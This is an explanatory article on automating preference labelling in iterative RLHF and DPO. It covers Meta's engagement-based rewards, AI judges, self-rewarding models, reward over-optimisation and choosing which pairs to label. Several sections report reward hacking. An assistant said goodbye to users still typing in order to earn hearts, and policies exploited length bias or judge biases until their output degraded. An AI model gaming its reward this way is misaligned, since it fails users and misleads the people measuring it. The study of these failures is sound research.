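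The assistant also learned to say goodbye more often, with the share of responses containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.8% under the stronger reward. People often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, so these responses were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. The assistant sometimes kept saying goodbye to users who were still typing, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues also found that their predictor was poor at distinguishing true responses from false ones and penalised some appropriate refusals.

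For CharacterFlywheel, Meta limited its use of user signals. Predicted user reactions help rank responses during rejection sampling, alongside the preference reward model's scores. A biased signal can then favour the wrong response among a handful that the models have already written, but the policy isn't trained to maximise that signal over thousands of steps, which could teach it new ways to exploit the bias. Annotators' comparisons remain the main source of the reward.

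### Engagement and welfare over a longer period

Even a reward model that predicted engagement perfectly could make the product worse for users. People may chat more because they enjoy the conversation, find it useful, or have become dependent on it. Meta's metrics don't distinguish between these reasons, and a seven-day test can't show whether people's interest lasts or how it affects them.

A four-week randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found reasons for concern. Every weekday, 2,028 British adults talked for 5 to 10 minutes to versions of Llama-3.1-70B, the open model on which Meta built CharacterFlywheel. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others formal and distant.

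In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. At the rates of change in the trial, it would still have been more than 9 points after five weekday sessions, so a one-week test would have missed most of the decline. (Meta measures activity and not ratings, so the two might not decline together.)

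But participants grew more attached as the weeks passed. They became sadder about ending their conversations, and this increase was steeper with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions also made people more likely to want AI companionship in future, but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding version, one additional person showed signs of growing dependence, wanting the AI more while liking it less.

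The trial did not test Meta's characters, and most participants showed no such pattern, but it does show that engagement in the first week is a poor guide to welfare. The trial enrolled only adults. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its characters worldwide while it developed a special version for them, according to *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026).

All the CharacterFlywheel results come from one company studying its own product. Outsiders can't repeat the live tests, and Meta acknowledges that the overall growth in engagement was not entirely due to new models. The results may not transfer to assistants that people use mainly for work. On MBPP, a basic programming benchmark, the standard 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solved 86.0% of the problems. Version 7 solved 66.6%, and version 14 solved 55.8%.

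## Can AI judges label each round automatically?

Meta's reward models needed regular batches of human comparisons to stay accurate on new conversations. An automatic labeller would have to stay accurate as the policy changes, without those comparisons. Open research has tested several ways to do this, mostly in 2024 and 2025 and with models that are now small or old.

### A fixed reward model labels every round

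The simplest approach is to train a reward model once and let it label the new responses in every later round. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published a full recipe for teams that can't afford annotators, along with their code, data and models. They trained the reward model on a mixture of public preference datasets. The policy was Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning, and each of the three rounds had four steps:

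1. Take 20,000 prompts from public datasets.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy, half of them at a higher temperature (a setting that makes the output more varied).
3. Score the responses with the reward model, and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one.
4. Train the policy with DPO on the pairs from all rounds so far, keeping the original supervised model as the reference.

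Only the AlpacaEval 2 figures below correct for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Three rounds | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Three rounds, with a penalty for length | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| Three rounds, with a different reward model (UltraRM-13B) | 20.7 | 24.3 |

The choice of reward model mattered as much as the fresh responses. Three rounds of training with UltraRM-13B did worse on AlpacaEval 2 than offline DPO. UltraRM's scores correlated more strongly with response length (0.19, compared with 0.06 for the main reward model), and it was weaker at judging reasoning. Dong and colleagues suggest that UltraRM may reward code with many comments, which look helpful but don't help a person.

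The length penalty subtracted 0.001 from the reward for every character, so an extra 1,000 characters lowered the reward by one point. Responses became 42% shorter. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 6.8 points and the Arena-Hard score fell by 7, so whether the penalty helped depends on the benchmark.

Dong and colleagues made their final choice, the model in the third row, after people looked at its responses to randomly chosen prompts. Another version scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, but did much worse on academic tests.

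### Longer answers in every round

A small bias towards length can grow quickly, because each round starts from a policy that has already learned to write more. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three rounds of DPO, using labels from a fixed 34-billion-parameter reward model. The first round used stored pairs, and the other two used fresh responses. The average response grew from 1,376 characters to about 5,600, much of it repetition.

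Their remedy adds a length term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\text{margin} + \alpha\,(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\alpha$ is 0.02. Suppose the margin is still zero and the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The extra term is +2, so the loss is the same as if the policy already gave the correct order a probability of 88%, and the pair has little influence on the next update. If the chosen response is instead 100 tokens shorter, the term is −2 and the pair has about seven times as much influence. The policy therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the better response is also shorter.

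| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| DPO on stored pairs | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 |
| Three rounds | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 |
| Three rounds with the length term | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 |

Liu and colleagues present the 50.5% win rate against GPT-4 Preview, a model from late 2023, as evidence that they raised a 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-4 level. Their other results don't support that. On Arena-Hard, DPO on stored pairs did slightly better than three rounds of training with the length term. The score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 72.0 to 65.8.

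The headline number also depends on GPT-4's preferences, because GPT-4 both ranked the responses that trained the reward model and judged the benchmark responses. AI judges may have a self-preference bias, meaning that they favour text resembling their own. A policy trained this way could score well by learning to write what GPT-4 prefers, and no human raters checked whether people preferred it too.

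### A separate AI judge at every step

The online method of Guo and colleagues uses a prompted AI judge, normally PaLM 2-L, to compare two fresh responses at every training step. AI judges can favour a response because of its position, so the judge scores each pair in both orders and the method averages the results. Human raters clearly preferred this method to offline DPO.

Such a method needs very cheap labels. The policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 comparisons, which is slightly more than Meta collected from annotators in its largest weekly batch for Llama 2.

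Labels taken directly from an AI judge worked much better than labels from a frozen reward model trained on the same judge's preferences. Guo and colleagues trained such a model on PaLM 2-L's choices between stored responses, then used it to label fresh responses for online DPO. The resulting policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons with a policy trained on PaLM 2-L's direct labels. Both policies learned from PaLM 2-L's preferences, so the gap probably came from errors in the reward model and from its not being updated as the policy changed.

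The quality of the judge also mattered a great deal. The policy in these summarisation runs was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of three sizes, and another model, Gemini Pro, determined the win rates:

| Judge during training | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS (same size as the policy) | 82.3% | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% |

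When the judge was no bigger than the policy, online training did worse than offline DPO trained on human labels in Gemini Pro's evaluation, and about as well in human ratings (3.41 out of 5, against 3.46 for offline DPO). Fresh responses did not make up for the weaker labels. Online training did better on requests for help, where PaLM 2-XS labeled responses from a larger policy, PaLM 2-S. That policy beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time, compared with 89.3% when PaLM 2-L labeled the responses instead.

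AI judges are much better now than in the days of PaLM 2, and a company training a small model can use a judge far more capable than the model it is training. But a company training the strongest model available will have a judge only about as capable as the policy, as in the top row of the table.

Rewriting the judge's instructions is much quicker than collecting new preferences. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer responses that were "helpful and short", the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90. With "helpful and very short", it fell to 40. Human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and then 3.26, barely above the starting model's 3.19. Someone still had to decide whether shorter responses were worth the lower quality.

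Instructions need testing, because small differences in format can have large effects. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared two five-point scales on the same model. One asked the judge to add a point for each of five criteria, such as relevance and clarity. The other asked it to choose one of five descriptions of overall quality. The judge put two responses in the same order as human annotators 65.1% of the time with the first scale and only 26.6% with the second. (A figure so far below 50% probably reflects many tied scores.)

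Some prompts instruct the judge to be fair. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), for example, uses a prompt that tells the judge to ignore the order, length and names of the responses. Guo and colleagues swap the order of the responses and average the results, which is a more reliable way to reduce position bias because it doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction.

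Even a fair binary choice by an AI judge doesn't show how much better the preferred response is. *Direct Advantage Regression* treats this as a bottleneck and trains on the judge's scores instead.

### Updating the labeller as the policy changes

Asking a strong judge about every pair is expensive, while a frozen reward model is cheap but goes out of date. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) combines the two. A reward model labels most of the fresh responses. At intervals, an expensive labeller compares a small number of recent pairs, usually those whose two responses got the closest scores from the reward model. These labels update both the reward model and the policy.

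The tests used tasks where a program could calculate the true reward. In one, the policy had to fit as many words as possible from a list of 30 into a short text. The run used 1,600 initial labels and 4,000 more during training, and the reward model supplied another 64,000.

Singhal and colleagues knew the true reward, so they could check the reward model throughout training. On most tasks, the accuracy of a frozen reward model trained on 50,000 comparisons fell as the policy changed, sometimes to about 50%. The updated reward model used far fewer labels, but it stayed better than chance and sometimes improved. Meta saw a similar drop in production, but the users and their requests may have changed there too. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the true reward never changed, which suggests that changes in the policy caused the drop.

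Updating the reward model also reduced the number of expensive labels needed. On one task, about 100 new expensive labels were enough to match the reward that training on expensive labels alone reached with 300. The method showed no clear saving on arithmetic. In a more realistic chat experiment, GPT-4 supplied 500 new labels for about $60, or 12 cents each. GPT-4 scored the policy higher than the alternatives, but the method had no consistent advantage on AlpacaEval 2.

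In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly updated the reward model that labelled solutions to maths problems. The reward model scores each step of a solution, and the solution's overall score is that of its worst step. In each round, the policy generated solutions to training problems, DeepSeek-V3 marked the solution steps for about 7,500 queries, and they trained the reward model on these marks. The updated reward model then picked the best and worst solutions for DPO.

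Over three rounds, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of maths problems rose from 56.7 to 62.7, then 64.0, then 65.8. Two-thirds of the gain came in the first round. To test whether the reward model also improved, Tu and colleagues had each version choose the best of 64 solutions. Each updated version scored 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than the previous one. They did not run all three rounds with a frozen reward model, so the value of updating it is uncertain, but these differences suggest that it was small.

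Checking the reward model's scores against known answers also helped. In separate one-round experiments, Tu and colleagues looked for solutions that the reward model scored highly but whose final answers were wrong, and used them as rejected responses. This raised the average from 62.8 to 64.0. The method trains the policy against errors that the reward model misses, but it requires problems with known answers, which rules out requests for advice or a poem.

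### The policy judges its own responses

Yuan and colleagues go further and use one model as both policy and judge. If training makes the model better at following instructions, and judging is just another instruction-following task, each round might also produce a better judge for the next.

Yuan and colleagues started with the Llama 2 70B model, 3,200 human-written example answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model had written the reasoning in the judging examples, and they kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings. In each round, a separate fixed model wrote new prompts. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt and gave every response three separate scores out of five. For each prompt, the responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO.

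| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on example answers only | | 65.1% | |
| Trained on both sets of examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round of self-judging | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2 and are not corrected for length, so some of the improvement may come from answers more than doubling in length. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, Yuan and colleagues themselves preferred the later models. Gains were small on maths and reasoning.

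Most of the improvement in judging came from examples selected with human rankings, which raised agreement by 13.6 points. Two rounds of self-training added another 3.0. The test also used a fixed set of human-written responses. A judge can improve on those while getting worse at judging the policy's current responses, where Singhal and colleagues found that frozen reward models failed.

After the first examples, this method doesn't train the model's judging directly. A follow-up called Meta-Rewarding adds a third role, in which the model evaluates its own judgements and learns from the better ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the aim is to keep the judge improving so that the policy doesn't learn to exploit it. Meta-Rewarding also corrects for length. But the same model fills all three roles, so the mistake that led it to a wrong judgement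 may also lead it to approve that judgement.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) deals with the weakness in maths by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole.

### Using DPO's own reward

A policy trained with DPO can also label responses without a judging prompt, because it has an implicit reward for each one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use this reward to rank 16 new responses to each prompt, then run DPO again on the best and worst.

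For example, if the last round made one response 20 times as probable and another twice as probable, then with $\beta = 0.1$ their rewards are 0.30 and 0.07, so the first is preferred. In effect, the method pushes the policy further in the direction it has just moved, including on responses that weren't in the original data.

The raw rewards strongly favoured length, with chosen responses on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty for each character and adjust its size until the average difference is close to zero. They also mix the new pairs with an equal number of old ones, so that the policy doesn't train only on its own opinions. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores after two rounds:

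| Source of labels | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| The original stored pairs again | 5.0 | 21.0 |
| The policy, prompted to give scores from 0 to 5 | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| The policy's implicit reward | 20.7 | 27.6 |

After one round, Zephyr scored 15.9 without the length penalty, 19.0 with it, and 14.9 when Chen and colleagues doubled it. They also tuned some of their settings on AlpacaEval 2 itself, which probably makes the final scores a little too high.

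On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in their work on preference distillation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward does well on responses close to those of the policy it came from, which may explain the difference, but their test is too small to confirm this.

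Their experiment also contains less human judgement than it appears to. They describe the original pairs, from the UltraFeedback dataset, as human preferences, but Singhal and colleagues say its labels came from GPT-4. OpenAI models therefore supplied the first labels, the test of agreement and the AlpacaEval 2 verdicts.

### Errors that carry over into the next round

When the policy labels its own responses, a mistake in one round becomes training data for the next. Singhal and colleagues tried this in their loop, using the policy's implicit reward in place of a separate reward model. Training failed to converge on two of the four tasks and did poorly on a third. It did best on the fourth, where the true reward closely resembled the implicit reward because it was also a difference between two models' log-probabilities.

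Keeping the labeller separate from the policy seems to matter more than the type of labeller. A second DPO model, trained only on the expensive labels, worked about as well as an ordinary reward model. Singhal and colleagues think the self-judging policy failed because training on its own noisy labels corrupted its judgement.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme form of self-judging, in which the reward for a response is the log-probability that the current policy gives it. The current policy also serves as the reference model. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

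$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \pi_t(y \mid x)\Big) = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and $\beta = 1$. Each ideal round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. After one round, they are 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. After three rounds, they are 0.86, 0.14 and about two in a million.

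This calculation doesn't depend on whether A is a good answer. The procedure makes the policy more reliable if its most likely response is usually right, and consistently wrong if that response is usually wrong. Either way, the responses lose their variety, and by the third round about three-quarters of sampled pairs would contain the same response twice, leaving the labeller nothing to compare.

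Real loops use better rewards than this, but they may have a milder version of the same effect. In Tu and colleagues' best one-round run, the share of competition-style maths problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved on its single most likely attempt rose from 64.2% to 75.8%. The share it solved at least once in eight attempts rose only from 87.8% to 88.8%. Training mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

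As responses become more alike, judges also find it harder to tell them apart. Many responses in Yuan and colleagues' data received a score of 4, and Chen and colleagues suspect that whole-number scores stop being informative once most responses are good. Averaging several scores helps, as does sampling more responses and keeping only the best and worst. When labels are expensive, it makes sense to choose close pairs instead, because they give developers more information about where the reward model is unsure, although Singhal and colleagues found that choosing pairs at random usually worked about as well.

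Self-judging has not yet produced the steady improvement its designers hoped for. Chen and colleagues saw no further gains after three rounds. Yuan and colleagues stopped at their third model and expect the gains to level off. A year later, *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), which trains a model to be a better judge, still listed continuous improvement through self-rewarding as unfinished work.

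### The work left for people

None of these methods requires annotators to compare each new batch, but all of them depend on choices or data from outside the loop.

| Method | Source of labels | Main result | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO (Dong and colleagues) | Frozen reward model | 31.3 on AlpacaEval 2, against 22.5 for offline DPO | Prompts, the original comparisons and the choice of final model |
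| DPO with a length term (Liu and colleagues) | Frozen reward model | 50.5% against GPT-4 Preview, but lower maths scores | Prompts and the strength of the length term |
| Online AI feedback (Guo and colleagues) | Separate AI judge | Beats offline DPO if the judge is much larger than the policy | Prompts, judging instructions and inspection of checkpoints |
| D2PO (Singhal and colleagues) | Reward model, updated with a few expensive labels | The labeller stays better than chance as the policy changes | Prompts, the labelling budget and a trusted source of labels |
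| Multi-round DPO (Tu and colleagues) | Reward model, updated with DeepSeek-V3's marks | Maths average rises from 56.7 to 65.8 | Problems with known answers and marking instructions |
| Self-rewarding (Yuan and colleagues) | The policy, prompted as a judge | Win rate doubles, and so does length | Example answers, human rankings and a scoring scale |
| Bootstrapping (Chen and colleagues) | The policy's implicit reward | Gains of 8 to 9 points, but none beyond three rounds | A policy already trained with DPO, and its preference data |

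Software can help decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers with the previous checkpoint's. Singhal and colleagues picked one of their chat checkpoints by the reward model's score. Choosing by that score is riskier when the same reward model also supplies the labels, as it did for Meta's version 12.

Running the loop is no longer the hard part, because a small team can connect open tools so that sampling, scoring and training follow one another without anyone present. Dong and colleagues and Singhal and colleagues both used TRL, an open library from Hugging Face that includes DPO training. Dong and colleagues generated their responses with vLLM, an open program for running language models quickly. Chen and colleagues trained their comparison reward model with OpenRLHF, another open framework.

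It is much less certain that the labels are good enough to use unchecked. None of these experiments compared AI labels with human labels for fresh responses over several rounds. Until someone does, the safest designs keep the judge separate from the policy and regularly check it against a source the policy can't influence. That source could be an answer key, a stronger model or, as in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a small amount of expert feedback.

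## How few human labels can keep an automatic loop on target?

How much expert feedback a loop needs depends on how soon its labeller's errors start to steer the policy wrong. Suppose 16 responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of one point. On average, the reward model will score its top-ranked response about 1.8 points too high, and training will then make the policy write more like that response.

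While the policy is still poor, real improvements raise the score much more than the reward model's errors do. Over-optimisation starts as those improvements run out and a larger share of each gain comes from the errors, such as scoring long answers too highly. The policy also drifts towards responses unlike any that annotators compared, where the errors are larger. Something like this probably happened to Meta's version 12.

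### When the proxy stops helping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the usual way to study this question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained a proxy reward model on its labels. As they trained a policy against the proxy, the policy's proxy score kept rising, while its gold score rose and then fell. They kept the proxy fixed, but a company that trains in rounds can correct it between rounds.

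Christine Ye and Joe Benton study that correction in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They also give a simple estimate of when a proxy is still useful. Let $A_{\text{proxy}}$ be the proxy's score for a response minus its average score for responses to the same prompt, and define $A_{\text{expert}}$ in the same way from a trusted expert's scores. One small training step against the proxy then changes the expert's average score by roughly

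$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[A_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)\, A_{\text{expert}}(x,y)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The average is over responses that the current policy writes, so a proxy can become harmful without changing at all.

Suppose the expert gives four stories 70, 60, 50 and 40, which puts them 15, 5, −5 and −15 points from the average. If the proxy puts them at +10, 0, 0 and −10, the average product is 75 and the step should help. If the proxy scores the worst story highest, putting the four at −10, 0, 0 and +10, the average product is −75 and the step does harm.

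In practice the estimate was too optimistic, and usually predicted an improvement even when the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suspect this is because a policy can collapse suddenly into incoherent, invented or overlong text, while improvements come slowly.

### Fresh critiques every few hundred steps

Ye and Benton chose two tasks that have no checkable answer. In one, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote 1,000-word short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read proposals for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment. A stronger model, Claude Opus, served as the expert in place of a person. It wrote a long critique of each piece and gave it a score out of 100.

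They first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans, but it took on the order of 100,000 gradings. They then tried to get the same gain with fewer expert gradings. A copy of the policy's starting model graded responses as the proxy during training, while the expert graded only occasional samples.

In the most successful version, the expert grades a first batch of responses, and the proxy learns to reproduce the whole grading, including the critique. The policy trains against the proxy for a few hundred steps. The expert then grades a batch from the latest policy, the proxy trains on those gradings, and the policy resumes training from where it stopped. With the smallest budget for stories, the expert provided 3,000 gradings at first and another 1,500 every 500 steps.

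The table shows how much of the full gain each kind of proxy recovered and how many fewer expert gradings it needed than direct training.

| Proxy | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with the expert's own instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Prompted with a rubric based on the expert's critiques | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques, smaller batches | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
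| Fine-tuned on critiques, larger batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Prompting reached its limit quickly. A strong model wrote the rubric after comparing the expert's gradings with the proxy's, and wrote a new one whenever the policy began to over-optimise. Only the first correction helped much on stories, and the rubric did no better than the expert's original instructions on research plans. Ye and Benton also tried using feedback to improve the policy's instructions without changing its weights, which gained nothing on stories and 25% on research plans.

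Even the runs that used fewer human labels needed a lot of expert work. For the stories graded with rubrics, "20 times fewer" means roughly 7,500 gradings and "3 times fewer" means roughly 50,000. If a person needed half an hour to critique and score a story, 7,500 gradings would take 3,750 hours. That would cost about $170,000 at the $45 an hour reported for copywriters, or $1.5 million at the $400 reported for lawyers. Recovering the last fifth of the gain would take the larger number of gradings and cost more than six times as much.

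In the prompted runs, Ye and Benton used most of the gradings to check the proxy. Ten graded stories were enough to write a rubric, but they used 800 to measure how well each proxy agreed with the expert. After every 50 training steps, they used another 100 to check whether the policy had started to over-optimise. They checked frequently because they found the damage hard to reverse.

Fine-tuned proxies were more robust, so Ye and Benton could update them at fixed intervals without these checks. But fine-tuning needed a large first batch of gradings. After training on only a few, the Qwen proxy agreed with the expert less than it had before training.

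### Labels from a partly trained policy

The proxy learned things from the later batches that it could not learn from the first. Ye and Benton took the story-grading proxies from three successive iterations and trained a new policy from the beginning against each one. All three proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on responses close to the starting policy's. After several hundred training steps, the second and third agreed with the expert more than the first did. Only the policies trained against the second and third proxies recovered the whole gain.

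This result comes close to isolating the value of fresh labels, which most experiments on fresh responses don't measure. But the later proxies had also learned from more gradings in total, which could explain some of the difference.

It also suggests that a company can recover from over-optimisation by keeping the improved labeller, discarding the damaged policy and starting again from a clean one. Anthropic did something similar with its early assistant, training a new model in each iteration on all the data so far.

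The evidence for repeated updates is weaker on research plans. Haiku over-optimised more suddenly, and further updates often failed to bring its proxy closer to the expert. Its full recovery may therefore be due more to the first batch than to the later ones.

### Why critiques beat bare scores

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict only the expert's score. It used as many gradings as the largest critique-based run on stories, yet the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every iteration. Each new batch of gradings brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

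But critiques without scores worked as well as critiques with them. The proxy first graded each story using the expert's critique, then learned to produce the same grading without it. With the smallest budget, this recovered about 80% of the gain. Experts may therefore not need to give scores, which people often find hard to do consistently.

A score of 62 marks a story as mediocre without identifying the reason. The ending might be clichéd, the plot might not make sense, or the score might be slightly off, since Opus's repeated gradings of one story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. A proxy can match such scores by relying on any feature that happened to correlate with them in the sample, such as unusual vocabulary, and the policy will then learn to produce more of that feature. A critique that identifies the clichéd ending gives the proxy a specific flaw to check for in the next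 story, even if the policy's style has since changed.

However, the score-only proxy gave its number immediately, while the others wrote a critique first, so some of their advantage may come from reasoning before scoring and not from anything the expert wrote. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a proxy that reasons at length but learns only from the expert's scores.

Using Opus as the expert is a bigger limitation. Its instructions for stories gave it one fixed taste, including a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophical musing, and it could grade tens of thousands of stories without tiring. Human experts disagree with one another, so a proxy trained on their critiques would have to learn from contradictory advice. Opus also judged the final results, so the 80% of the gain recovered is a share of the improvement as rated by Opus. The savings were measured on only two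 tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and may not carry over to human experts.

### Choosing which pairs to label

When labels are scarce, developers want to use them on the pairs that will improve the model most. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested this with iterative DPO in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. They trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 stored pairs, then had it write eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. For each prompt, they chose one of the 28 possible pairs to label.

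Their rule used the DPO margin, the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, which they could calculate before anyone labelled the pair. They compared labelling the pair with the smallest gap, the pair with the largest gap, and a random pair. Labelling the smallest-gap pairs produced the best policy, followed by random pairs and then largest-gap pairs. The order was the same when they paired responses at random and used the gap to decide which prompts to label.

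A small gap means that the policy rates the two responses as about equally likely to win, so the label is likely to provide new information. If the policy correctly gives one response a 90% chance of winning, the label carries less than half as much information as it would if both responses were equally likely to win. In the experiment, the response the policy favoured won about 55% of the small-gap pairs and 61–63% of the large-gap pairs.

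Extra labels sometimes made results worse. Training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest gaps worked better than training on all 20,000. Yang and colleagues suggest that the policy overfits to pairs it is already confident about.

Over several rounds, choosing small gaps kept improving the policy, while choosing at random added little or nothing. Using more of the labels in the early rounds also worked better. Meta did the opposite for Llama 2, where the weekly batches grew enormously. The annotation-frequency study behind *BPO* split its labels evenly, so it doesn't help show which schedule is better.

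PairRM, a reward model, labeled the pairs in these experiments. It always picks a winner, but people find close pairs hard to judge. The gap between two responses can be small because the policy hasn't learned which is better, or because the responses are almost the same. In the second case, human annotators may have to guess, and Llama 2's reward model learned very little from pairs its annotators rated as near-ties. A company that pays human annotators should probably remove near-duplicates before choosing the pairs with the smallest gaps.

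Developers can also choose prompts before the policy writes any responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, group similar prompts and test a few from each group. They then favour groups where the policy gives the losing response a higher probability than the winning one, but occasionally return to neglected groups. This achieved similar results with about a third of the computation. A reward model did the labelling, so the method saved no human work, but a company could use the same idea to decide which kinds of prompts to send to annotators.

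### Making the policy try something new

These rules can only choose among responses that the policy has already written. An exploration bonus changes the training itself, so that the policy writes less familiar responses and the labeller gets to judge them. XPO, a method from 2024, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \kappa\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

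The positive constant $\kappa$ controls the strength of the bonus. Training reduces the loss, so the new term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model often generates. That probability shifts to other responses, including some that nobody has compared.

In the earlier example with three responses, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the only label records that A beat B. Two policies fit that label equally well. The first shifts probability from A and B to C (0.30, 0.05 and 0.65), and the second shifts it from B to A (0.77, 0.13 and 0.10). The average in the new term is −1.84 for the first policy and −1.18 for the second, so the bonus favours the policy that shifts probability to C.

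This makes sense only in a loop with a reliable labeller, whose next batch of labels will show whether C is any good.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that under the usual KL penalty, the exploration bonus in XPO and similar methods has no effect on the resulting policy when it takes its exact theoretical form. XPO can still work because its implementation departs from the theory. They also propose a General Exploratory Bonus, which they prove favours responses the reference model rarely generates. XPO's term is a special case of this bonus, and other versions replace the logarithm with a different increasing function of the probability, such as the probability itself.

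The gains on chat were small. After three rounds with a reward model as the labeller, Llama-3-8B trained with ordinary DPO won 73.1% of comparisons with its starting model. The win rate was 72.4% with XPO and between 74.3% and 75.0% with three versions of the new bonus. On AlpacaEval 2, two of those versions beat ordinary DPO and one did slightly worse.

The bonus helped more when good answers were rare. Li and colleagues removed about 5,000 maths problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts and trained it on the remaining 12,000, using a program to check the answers. They then gave it 16 attempts at each competition problem in OlympiadBench. It solved 57.8% of them at least once after ordinary DPO and about 65% with the bonus.

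Unfamiliar responses are useful only if the labeller compares them with the right alternatives. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with one good response and two equally bad ones. VPO, a method related to XPO, can favour the bad responses because their comparison with the good one is uncertain. The policy then writes almost nothing else. Since VPO takes both responses in each pair from the current policy, the labeller keeps comparing the bad responses with each other, and the policy never learns that the good one is better. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy has at least a 16% chance of remaining far below the best achievable result for about 11,000 comparisons.

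XPO avoids this by comparing a new response with one from the reference model. But if the reference model usually writes poor answers, the new response nearly always wins, so the labels don't show which of several good answers is best. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the latest policy with one from the policy before it, so both responses improve as training continues. They prove that this avoids the exponential waste, but only for a fixed list of possible responses, not for a language model. Meta's annotators did something similar for Llama 2 when they chose between responses from two versions of the model.

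### Why selection may not always help

Ye and Benton also tried to choose the most informative samples, but neither of the two rules they tested produced a better proxy than choosing at random. One rule picked the responses for which the proxy's repeated scores varied most, and the other picked those where the proxy and the expert disagreed most.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on DPO. Ye and Benton tested selection only for prompted proxies, whose instructions contain five or ten examples. Two prompts made from the same examples differed more in quality than the selection rules did on average, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect. Yang and colleagues instead selected thousands of pairs and trained the policy directly on all of them.

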